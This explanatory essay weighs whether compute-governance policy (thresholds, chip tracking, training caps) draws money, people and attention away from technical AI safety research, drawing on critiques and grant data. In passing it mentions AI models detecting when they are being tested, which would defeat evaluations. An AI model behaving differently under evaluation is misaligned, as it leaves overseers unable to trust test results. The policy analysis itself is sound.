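# Does work on compute monitoring and regulation come at the expense of other AI safety research?

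## What would it mean for compute policy to crowd out safety research?

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems, measured in chips, chip-hours or total arithmetic operations. Compute policy is work on monitoring, reporting, limiting or allocating compute through law or international agreement. The term covers the rules themselves, research on them and campaigns for them. In technical safety research, scientists and engineers try to make AI systems behave as intended and to find out whether they do.

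People who worry about advanced AI can support both compute policy and technical safety research, but some object that compute policy takes money, staff and public attention away from the research. Economists call it crowding out when one activity grows and another shrinks because both draw on the same scarce resource. People use the crowding-out objection to make at least three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

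### Why regulators look at chips

"Compute" can mean either hardware or the amount of calculation a task uses. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al., 2025) distinguishes the two and compares the amount of calculation to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed, in operations per second, is then like the car's speed. Rules about where chips are located concern the hardware, while rules that limit the size of a training run concern the amount of calculation. Lawyers and engineers count that amount in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a chip performs. A training run of 10^25 operations involves ten trillion trillion of these steps.

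*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the most thorough case for regulating compute. An AI developer needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. The paper argues that compute is the easiest of these for a government to regulate, because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because very few companies can make it.

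Compute is detectable, meaning that a large training run is hard to hide. A run takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in one place, and the chips need power and cooling. Sastry and colleagues find that an Amazon cluster with 20,000 H100s (then Nvidia's leading AI chip) would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Satellite images should reveal most data centres of that size, although a determined government could put one underground.

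Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. It is also rivalrous, meaning that while one user occupies a chip's capacity, nobody else can use that capacity. Ideas are different because anyone can copy a published algorithm for free. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

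Inspectors can measure the quantity of compute by counting chips and looking up how fast each one runs. Outsiders already do a rough version of this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the world had the equivalent of about 16 million H100s in operation at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that new capacity doubles every nine months.

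The supply chain for advanced chips is also highly concentrated. Sastry and colleagues report that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines TSMC depends on, and that Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors. A government with influence over these three companies can therefore influence most of the world's new AI hardware. When Sastry and colleagues rated each input to AI on the four properties, compute scored high on all of them, while data, algorithms and talent scored high on none.

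None of this lets a regulator see what is happening inside a data centre. A regulator who knows that a building holds 20,000 chips still doesn't know which model the chips are training unless the owner reports it or somebody checks. A fairly optimistic United Nations (2025) brief on verification lists the amount of compute, its location and its division between training and inference (running a finished model) among the things outsiders can check today or in the near future.

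### What compute policy looks like in practice

In November 2024, AISafety.info, a site with introductory articles on AI risk, wrote that governments had few compute policies in place and that much of the research was exploratory. There are more policies now, and they vary considerably in what they require.

The most common kind is a duty to report models trained with more than a set amount of compute, called a compute threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first threshold, at 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's threshold is lower. In the European Commission's published text of the AI Act, Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission. The Commission's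 AI Office gained its enforcement powers over such models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026).

In the United States, individual states have acted instead. California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Only a handful of models were over that threshold in mid-2026. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028.

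Companies that cross a compute threshold take on duties that have little to do with chips. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and all frontier developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit. Pistillo and colleagues treat the threshold as a filter that picks out models for closer examination by other methods. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the purpose of the California law as generating evidence about AI risks that later policy can use. Much of the work of producing that evidence is safety evaluation, so a compute threshold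 may create demand for technical research while also competing with it.

Chip location checks have the narrower aim of stopping smuggling. The current example is the US Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. According to Newsroom America (2026), this would be done through inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chip. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (2026) that congressional leaders had cleared the act for the annual defence bill by early December.

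A cap on training would go much further, but so far it has only been proposed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted one for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require official approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. By their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, took about four times as much compute as the cap would allow. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the same draft, lists what else such a cap would need: monitors on the hardware, close tracking of chip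 production, international verification, and limits on research that would make the threshold easier to get around.

The remaining kind regulates how companies divide the compute they have. For instance, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests that US companies might have to use 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish.

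The resources compute policy needs therefore depend heavily on the policy. A threshold is a number in a statute, and developers do most of the measuring. A worldwide cap needs diplomats, on-site inspectors and engineers who can design tamper-resistant chips. Advocates of either policy are "working on compute", but a cap would require much more money and patience.

### The research that might lose out

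The usual branches of technical safety research are alignment, interpretability and evaluation. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) names these three when describing how Anthropic counts its own safety work. Alignment researchers look for training methods that give a model the goals and habits its developers intended. Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a trained model to work out how it produces its outputs. Evaluators test what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether it behaves differently when the situation looks like a test.

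The line between safety research and capability research, which makes AI systems more capable, is blurry. The AI Futures Project expects most research in AI companies to mix the two. For example, a method that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Any estimate of what safety research gains or loses is therefore uncertain, because it depends on which work counts as safety research.

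### Three complaints that sound alike

There is decent evidence for a version of the complaint that compute policy achieves little. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites a post by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, saying that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. California's definition of a frontier model excludes models below that threshold, however capable they are. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about an eighth as many in two years, and a fixed threshold would miss it.

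Even if all of that is right, technical research may not have lost anything. If a donor funded a useless compute law with money that would otherwise have gone to something unrelated to AI, the donor wasted the money, but technical researchers are no worse off.

Only the complaint about resources is a claim of crowding out, and it can be true even of an excellent policy. It is hard to test because it depends on how a grant, an employee's time or a committee hearing would otherwise have been used. If spending on compute policy and spending on technical research both rise in the same year, the complaint could still be true, because research spending might have risen faster without the competition. If a foundation funds a campaign for chip tracking, that does not prove the complaint, because the foundation might otherwise not have spent the money.

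The last complaint is that compute rules directly hinder research. Scher and colleagues propose that governments prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or endangers verification. A safety experiment that needed a training run above 10^24 operations would also be subject to their compute cap unless the authorities made an exception. This harm would occur even if passing the law took no resources from safety research.

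These problems are worth separating because they have different remedies. A weak threshold could be replaced with a better one, or with a trigger based on something other than compute. New funding might well fix crowding out, but it wouldn't fix a weak threshold or help a researcher whose experiment is illegal.

### What could run short

Four resources are plausible candidates: money, people, political and public attention, and compute itself.

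Compute policy could most obviously crowd out safety research by competing for money, though this depends less on the size of a funder's budget than on how the funder sets it. A foundation with a fixed annual budget for AI safety has less for laboratories after paying for lobbyists. The trade-off is much smaller for a foundation that funds whatever it judges good enough and raises its total to match.

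Whether compute policy draws people away from other safety research depends on who takes the jobs. A trade lawyer who drafts export rules probably wouldn't have worked on interpretability, but someone with a doctorate in machine learning who moves to a think tank might have, and can't do both full time.

It is harder to tell whether compute policy takes policymakers' attention away from safety research. A legislature passes a limited number of AI bills, and a hearing on chips may replace one on funding for safety research. But attention, unlike a budget, can grow with use. A senator who has spent a month on chip smuggling may be more willing to hear about model evaluations.

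Compute differs from the rest of the group because safety researchers compete for it, but campaigners for compute policy use hardly any and can work on laptops. A chip in use for something else is not available for a safety experiment, and Infobae reports that safety work received 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026. Compute policy starts to affect the supply of chips only when a rule takes effect. It may then help or hurt safety researchers, since a law can reserve chips for them or withhold chips from them.

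The same amount of compute policy work could do serious damage to technical safety research or almost none, depending on which resources it draws away. The damage is greatest when it takes the resource whose shortage currently limits progress. If technical research has plenty of money but too few experienced supervisors, for example, losing a supervisor would set it back far more than losing a grant, which would matter little.

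### Weighing the loss against the gain

The resource a policy uses up has an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use. Some simple algebra shows how that cost bears on the objection. Take one extra unit of effort on compute policy, which might be a million dollars or a year of somebody's work, and define four quantities:

- C is the direct value of that unit, leaving out any benefit that arrives by way of technical research.
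- T is the value of one unit of technical research.
- d is the displacement rate, the share of the unit that would otherwise have gone to technical research.
- k is the change that the policy makes to the value of the technical research that still goes on. It is positive if the policy gives researchers more time or access, say, and negative if the policy obstructs them.

C, T and k must be measured in the same unit, such as reduction in the risk of catastrophe. Technical research loses dT through displacement and gains k, so it is worse off if dT is greater than k. The world as a whole also gains C, so the overall change is C + k − dT, and the policy is a mistake overall only if dT is greater than C + k.

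As an invented example, suppose T = 1, C = 0.5, d = 0.3 and k = 0.1. Technical research loses 0.3 through displacement and gets 0.1 back, a net loss of 0.2. The policy's direct value is 0.5, so total value rises by 0.3. The policy would be worth adopting even though a technical researcher could correctly complain of being worse off.

The table below changes one number at a time.

| Case | Change for technical research | Change overall |
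|---|---|---|
| Starting case | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| No displacement (d = 0) | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| Heavy displacement (d = 0.7) | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Policy with no direct value (C = 0) | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Policy that obstructs research (k = −0.3) | −0.6 | −0.1 |

If the other numbers stay at their starting values, technical research suffers a net loss once d passes 0.1, but the policy does not become a mistake until d passes 0.6. Between those values, the complaint about resources is true but does not show that the policy is a mistake. The width of this range is C divided by T, so it depends on how highly one rates compute policy relative to research. For someone who thinks compute policy achieves nothing, C is zero, the range vanishes, and any net loss to research is a loss overall. This is probably why people so easily conflate the complaints in conversation. Someone who already thinks compute rules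 are useless will see "it takes money from research" as decisive, while someone who thinks they are valuable will see it as a drawback to minimize.

Dividing the benefits between C and k also takes some care. Scher and colleagues want to postpone superintelligence until researchers have worked out how to build it safely. Insofar as their agreement helps in this way, the benefit depends on what researchers do with the extra years, so it belongs in k. Including the extra years in C as well would count them twice. Scher and colleagues also expect a halt to help against misuse, mass unemployment and geopolitical instability, and those benefits belong in C.

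Budgets and career histories can provide some evidence about d. Estimates of C and T rest mostly on judgment, and the people making them tend to work in either compute policy or other safety research.

The test also ignores the value that resources from outside technical research would have had in their original uses. In the starting case, 70% of the unit comes from such sources, perhaps from campaigns on other AI laws or from charities with no connection to AI. If each unit would have been worth more than about 0.43 there, the loss exceeds the overall gain of 0.3, and the policy is a mistake for reasons unrelated to technical research.

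## Who has argued that effort spent on compute policy is misplaced, and why?

Most published criticism of compute policy is about whether the policy works. Critics argue that thresholds pick out the wrong models, that limits on who can build AI won't hold, or that better algorithms will soon make the rules obsolete. Hardly any of them show that technical safety research loses money or people to compute policy. Their criticism is still relevant, because the less a policy achieves, the harder it is to justify moving money or people to it from other work.

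### Thresholds as a measure of risk

In the most detailed critique of compute thresholds, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls the thresholds of the time "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her main premise is that training compute is a poor and worsening guide to what a model can do. On a public leaderboard, the best average score among small models (up to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) rose from about 39% to about 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Developers achieved such gains by cleaning their data, improving their training methods, and training small models on the output of larger ones.

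Hooker also objects that training compute doesn't reflect improvements made to a finished model, such as letting it reason at length or search documents. Two models with the same operation count look equally risky even if only one has had safety training. No government explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 operations as its threshold. Researchers can forecast how well a larger model will predict text, but they are bad at forecasting which abilities it will gain. President Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. At least one model soon exceeded it sixfold without seeming much more dangerous than its predecessors, and a developer could avoid it by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

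All this supports the complaint that compute policy achieves little. Hooker wants a moving threshold that gives extra scrutiny to the top 5–10% of each year's models, ranked on several measures. She doesn't suggest that governments fund alignment research instead. She comes closest to arguing that compute policy displaces other work when she points out that governments are short of technical staff, and that the thresholds of 2024 covered almost no model then in use. But the work displaced in that case is oversight of existing models.

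In the previous section's algebra, her argument lowers C, the policy's direct value, but does not change the displacement rate. Lowering C can be enough to make the policy a net loss, as it would in the starting case if C were 0.1 instead of 0.5.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024), from the AI newsletter Transformer, replies to this kind of criticism. It was written a month after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had questioned the thresholds. It concedes that compute is a crude proxy for risk and defends thresholds only as a way to decide which models to test. A regulator would test every model above the threshold and restrict only those that did badly. Without a cheap first filter, it argues, every new model would need expensive tests that startups couldn't afford, and evaluators would spend most of their time on harmless models. Other possible filters, such as the number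 of users, can't be applied until the model is on the market. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, likewise describe thresholds as one tool among many, supplemented by capability tests.

Compute is also easier to observe than most alternatives. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), written with Google DeepMind staff, largely agrees with Hooker on the facts. OpenAI's o1 model scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on, and the extra training likely took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's original compute. The Epoch AI piece still defends keeping compute as a metric, because developers decide roughly how much to use before training starts, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the figure is roughly comparable across companies.

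Pretraining loss, the rival measure under discussion in late 2026, does worse on that last point. Proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it scores how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), quotes a staff member at the evaluation group METR who, speaking personally, thinks it is much better than compute alone because so much of the recent acceleration comes from gains in efficiency. But Mowshowitz points out that scores from different model families are hard to compare. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss also ignores everything after the first stage, which is one of the weaknesses Hooker found in compute.

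The filter defence depends on dangerous abilities appearing first in the models that took the most compute. That was a safer assumption in 2024 than it is now. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of the Claude models below 10^26 operations had advanced the frontier. He added that, because the rules relied on that number alone, they did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hooker seems right about the 10^26 threshold. But since June 2026 Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, so even a company with models below the current threshold wants to lower it rather than abolish it.

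### How long a compute rule stays useful

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 paper on monitoring chips, calls algorithmic progress the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based rules. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) give the best account of how the threat works in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The cost of training a model to a fixed standard falls because chips get cheaper and because better algorithms need fewer operations. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, projected that the cost of reaching any given level of capability would fall a thousandfold over five years, which amounts to halving every six months.

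Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of rising compute efficiency. The access effect means more people can afford a given capability each year, and the performance effect means each developer gets a better model for the same money. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach a new dangerous capability first, and everyone else follows after a delay. Heim and Pilz call this delay the critical period in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*.

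How long a compute rule stays effective depends on its purpose. A government that wants to stop anyone from training a model that can help design a pathogen has to monitor smaller and smaller amounts of compute each year, and eventually it can't. If it only wants the leading developers to test their models and report the results, the rule can work for as long as those developers also spend the most on compute. Pilz and colleagues accept that the first kind of rule gets harder to enforce, and they defend the second. But they acknowledge that the leaders' advantage shrinks if extra compute stops making models more useful, and that some biological tools need very little compute.

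A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated for two reasons: better algorithms let capable models fall below it, and cheaper chips and bigger budgets put more models above it. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, so the tenfold cut that Anthropic wants would make up for about 27 months of algorithmic progress. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26, so the lower threshold would also roughly double the number of models the regulator has to cover.

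The sooner a policy stops being useful, the more effort each year of protection takes. Suppose researchers, lawyers and campaigners spend 12 person-years getting a compute rule into law. If the rule is useful for six years, each year of protection takes two person-years that could have gone to something else. If it is useful for only two years, each takes six. The other work is no more valuable in the second case, but society gives up three times as much of it for each year of protection.

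However, renewing a rule should take less work than creating it, because the reporting channels and trained staff are already in place, although changing a number written into a statute may require a new vote. Safety research can also go out of date. For example, an evaluation loses much of its value once models can detect that they are being tested.

Supporters of compute policy have long accepted that it may be temporary. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, a GPT-4-era interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host worries that home computers might do the work of an AI supercomputer within a decade or two. Heim, a co-author of the efficiency papers, replies that the approach "buys us a couple of more years". Anthropic's figures suggest that this time could be shorter than people thought. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) calls these figures "really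 bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would let developers publish new algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than the planners assumed, smaller, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. A commenter replied that Anthropic had referred only to *most* of its models, so the largest may well have used more.

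A compute rule that works for only a couple of years may still be very valuable if somebody uses that time. Heim and Pilz want governments to use the critical period to prepare defences, and think it sometimes makes sense to prolong that period by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute. On that view, a short-lived rule could complement other safety work well, though it would be a poor substitute for it.

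### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as earlier technologies did, and that its main dangers come from people using it for their own ends. They oppose nonproliferation, by which they mean any policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as chip export controls or licences to build models. They would rather put the effort into resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA to protect against biological attacks, and helping hospitals and power grids find flaws in their own systems to protect against cyberattacks.

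Narayanan and Kapoor raise all three complaints. They argue at some length that nonproliferation won't work, because the know-how is already widespread and surveillance of data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. They also write that nonproliferation "directs attention away from more robust defenses", which is a claim of crowding out. Finally, they claim direct harm, objecting that if only a few companies can build the best models, only those companies' researchers will have the deep access that safety research needs. Nora Belrose has made a related argument against a pause in AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor give crowding out and direct harm about a sentence each, without evidence on how much attention has moved or who has lost access.

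In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) estimate that publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most. They conclude that if restrictions can gain only that much time, resilience should be the urgent priority. They also say that AI has no physical bottleneck equivalent to the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons.

Sastry and colleagues would presumably disagree, given how few companies make advanced chips. Part of the dispute is about what governments are trying to control. Chips are scarce, but a finished model is a file, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did. Chip controls can therefore delay the first model with a dangerous ability more easily than they can stop copies of it from spreading.

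Hooker gives reasons to value compute policy less, while Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to value the alternative more. If a year of an official's time could make hundreds of hospitals safer, spending that year on export controls would mean giving up a lot, even if the controls worked fairly well. Most of that alternative isn't technical safety research, though. Narayanan and Kapoor do want more money for research on AI risks, particularly for neglected questions such as how criminals actually use AI. They think current safety research focuses too heavily on harmful capabilities.

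Their argument also does not apply to much of existing compute policy. They support transparency requirements and incident reporting, which are the main duties that American state laws attach to compute thresholds, and they call export controls a modest intervention. Resilience also has limits. Pilz and colleagues point out that some abilities favour the attacker. For example, even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that testing models before release can give defenders time to prepare, that resilience needs the cooperation of many more actors than nonproliferation does, and that the US government has done little about it so far. If officials wouldn't have funded resilience anyway, dropping compute policy would not free up resources for it.

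### The political cost

AISafety.info's *How promising is compute usage regulation for AI governance?* raises a different concern, describing compute regulation as "more potentially adversarial" than supporting alignment research. It warns of political and geopolitical tension, citing US chip controls on China as an example. A compute rule may take away something a company wants, while the company can adopt a new alignment technique without giving up much. In *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, Scott Alexander describes how friendly safety advocates have been with AI developers and considers the argument that the advocates should behave more like environmental activists, including by agitating for regulation.

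The AISafety.info remark doesn't establish any of the three complaints. It does suggest that companies that resent a rule might share less with outside safety researchers. The size of this effect depends on the rule. The blogger Michael Dickens, in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* (2026), calls export controls "the closest thing to free win", because safety advocates and people who want faster AI progress both like them and only the chip makers have much reason to object. Anthropic is asking for a stricter threshold for itself. A worldwide cap on training would probably meet far more resistance, because it would stop the leading companies from doing much of their main work.

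Campaigners may also get a law they didn't ask for. *AI regulation is unsafe* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hearing at which Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's warning that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant its effect on jobs. The post takes this as a sign that politicians will use fear of AI for their own projects. The warning is fair for lobbying in general, but California has since passed a law with a compute threshold that addresses catastrophic risk.

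### The crowding-out claim in print

Few people seem to have published the full argument that work on compute policy comes at the expense of other AI safety research. The closest versions come from forum posts, not from funders or officials, and each covers only part of the argument.

One argument comes from *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (2023), a set of very short stories. In the first, a safety researcher called Alice is worried about what a new model can do. Her manager orders her to drop the matter and get the model past a government agency, which objects that the model is slightly worse at recognising certain faces. Everyone knows the law is out of date, but compliance is officially the safety team's job. In another story, regulators refuse compute for a harmless interpretability experiment while approving huge requests from large companies whose paperwork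 fits the forms. Regulation displaces safety research within a company in Alice's story and restricts it directly in the other.

The author uses the stories to illustrate patterns he expects under heavy regulation, so they describe a mechanism but can't show how common it is. Alice's problem also has little to do with compute. It would arise under any badly designed safety law and would be much less serious if her employer hired someone else to handle compliance.

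Dickens explicitly discusses opportunity cost, but he compares two kinds of policy. He wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until developers can prove it safe, and thinks time spent campaigning for weak rules would probably be better spent on strong ones. He is especially puzzled by rules that make companies disclose large training runs in advance, because he can't see what disclosure achieves unless some restriction follows.

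Others also think that policy work and technical research compete, but they favor policy. *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment* (2024) argues that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, put too much into alignment research and too little into campaigning for regulation. Its reasons are that much alignment research also makes AI more capable, and that outsiders can't study the best models.

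The full objection therefore has to be reconstructed. It needs two premises, that work on compute policy displaces a substantial amount of other safety research and that the lost research is worth more than what the policy achieves. The critics offer a good deal of support for the second premise, mostly by arguing that compute policy achieves little. They offer almost no support for the first, without which the objection isn't about crowding out. Dickens describes a case in which the first premise fails. He says that a safety organisation that spends most of its time on stronger measures gives up almost nothing by putting out a statement supporting California's law, because the bill isn't competing with a better one.

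## Has money for AI policy come out of money for technical research?

Money is the easiest resource to track, because foundations and governments publish many of their grants. Funding for both AI policy and technical safety research has grown greatly since 2015, but technical grants fell for a while just as policy grants began to rise quickly. Hardly any published figures separate compute policy from other policy work.

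### What the grant records show

A public dataset from July 2026 lists 323 events in the history of AI safety from 2005 to mid-2026, such as publications, grants and the founding of organisations. Each event has a date, a field and a primary source. The dataset includes 79 grants with stated amounts, totalling about $764 million.

Grants for technical AI safety research fell between 2021 and 2023, while grants for AI governance rose. Governance grants, which fund work on laws, institutions and companies' internal rules, came to only $0.4 million in 2018 and $3.6 million in 2021. They nearly tripled the next year, to $10.3 million, and reached $18.4 million in 2023. Technical research still received more in 2023, at $24.6 million, but in 2021 Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, had given $81.7 million to technical research.

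Technical grants fell by about $57 million between 2021 and 2023, while governance grants rose by about $15 million. Even if all the extra governance money had come out of technical research, it would explain only about a quarter of the fall. Yearly totals also vary widely because one large grant can dominate them. Open Philanthropy's technical giving rose from $6.6 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, and $30 million of the 2017 total was a single grant to OpenAI. The 2021 and 2023 figures may not cover the same kinds of grant, since the dataset's yearly totals use a broad mixed category for some years.

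The governance figures omit 2019, when Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. If that grant were counted in full in the year it was awarded, governance funding would peak in 2019, well before technical grants fell.

Governments started spending heavily in 2023. The dataset lists about $159 million from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, and its forerunner. Another $74 million comes from ARIA, a British agency that funds speculative research, and $36.5 million from Canada's AI safety institute. Some of these sums are announced multi-year budgets, so the money may not have reached recipients yet. Much of the money is for technical work such as evaluations. Recorded grants for evaluations rose from nothing before 2024 to about $97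 million by mid-2026, mostly from government institutes.

The dataset contains only the grants its author found, which are clearly a small share of all grants. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, made more than 200 grants for technical safety in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). That is over twice as many as the dataset records from all funders in two decades.

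Governance is also a much wider field than compute policy. Granted AI, a directory of funding opportunities, lists six subject areas in Coefficient Giving's call for governance proposals, including legal liability and international cooperation. Compute governance shares the first area with model evaluations and standards. The $18.4 million for 2023 is therefore an upper limit on the compute policy grants in the dataset, and the true amount was probably far smaller.

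### Evidence that could settle it

Even complete records wouldn't show whether policy funding had displaced technical funding, because displacement can happen while both are rising. Events such as the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 affect both by making donors more interested in everything to do with AI. If technical grants rose by $40 million in a year when they would have risen by $50 million without the policy grants, the records would show only the $40 million increase.

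A trade-off would be easier to see in a funder that pays for both kinds of work from one fixed budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, comes close. It plans to give away $20–40 million this year, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of who funds the field. Tallinn's priorities include data-centre certification and speed limits on AI, as well as safety specifications for AI systems.

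When a fund that supports both policy and technical work pays for a campaign, technical research doesn't necessarily lose the full amount, because the applicant who misses out might be another campaign group. If half of a $1 million policy grant would otherwise have gone to technical projects, technical research loses $500,000, a displacement rate of 0.5.

A researcher could use the fund's rankings to replace that guess with a measurement. Applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff have nearly identical scores, so luck largely decides which of them get the money. The researcher could follow the technical teams that narrowly missed out and compare them with those that narrowly won. Losing a place to a policy group would do little harm if most of the losing teams found another funder within a few months, but a lot if they shut down or shrank relative to the winners. Funders rarely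 publish the applications they reject, so outsiders can't make this comparison.

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 is another possible test, because it suddenly removed a funder of AI safety. The FTX Future Fund, which the exchange financed, had given the field at least $18.7 million, and perhaps $32 million, between February and August that year. After the collapse, some grantees had to return money. If other funders' budgets had been fixed, total funding would have fallen by the amount the fund had been giving, and policy and technical groups would have had to compete for what was left.

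The Survival and Flourishing Fund raised its total giving from $18.1 million in 2022 to $42.3 million in 2023, which roughly made up the shortfall. Governance grants also kept growing. But at least one laboratory lost funding. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, had received $6.6 million from FTX in July 2022. Its funding from Open Philanthropy then halved, from $10.7 million in 2022 to $5.3 million in 2023, the year governance grants nearly doubled. This is consistent with governance grants crowding out technical research, but one laboratory's grants can vary a lot from year to year for other reasons.

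The FTX collapse is a poor test of whether AI policy and technical research compete for money. ChatGPT came out the same month, so two large shocks affected donors at once. FTX also funded AI safety generally, so its exit mainly shows whether other donors will step in. A better test would be whether technical grants rose after a funder that paid only for policy work stopped giving.

### How fixed is the largest budget?

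Coefficient Giving, the most important private funder here, more than tripled its grants for technical safety, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in the March 2026 letter that the main bottlenecks in technical safety had become funding and talent, so diverting money from research at that point would have done real harm. He also acknowledged "some zero-sum budget decisions" between the organisation's funds, although nearly all the funds had larger budgets for 2026.

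Those figures allow a rough estimate of how much money compute policy would take from technical safety under a fixed budget. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025 to causes that included malaria, farm animals and housing, and less than 16% of it went to technical safety. If an extra dollar for compute policy came proportionally from everything else, technical safety would lose at most about 16 cents. It would lose more if the dollar came only from other AI work. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations), according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Technical safety received about 45% of that, so it would lose about 45 cents if the dollar came proportionally from those three areas.

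Both estimates fall between 0.1 and 0.6. In the invented starting case used earlier, research suffers a net loss above 0.1, but the policy isn't a mistake overall until 0.6. The estimates are probably too high for 2026, because the budget hasn't stayed fixed. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to the same AI portfolio in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion for the year, although Berger had warned in March that AI giving might not increase dramatically this year. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for a new alignment organisation, Resolution, is bigger than its entire technical safety programme was a year earlier.

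The limit on funding now seems to be the number of people who can assess grants. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a Coefficient Giving employee says that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that this money would otherwise usually sit in an account for another year. A commenter doubted this and named five organisations that they said could each absorb another $10 million. The reply was that some groups want money from other donors, some could use more but not well enough to meet the standard for a grant, and others are waiting for staff to assess them.

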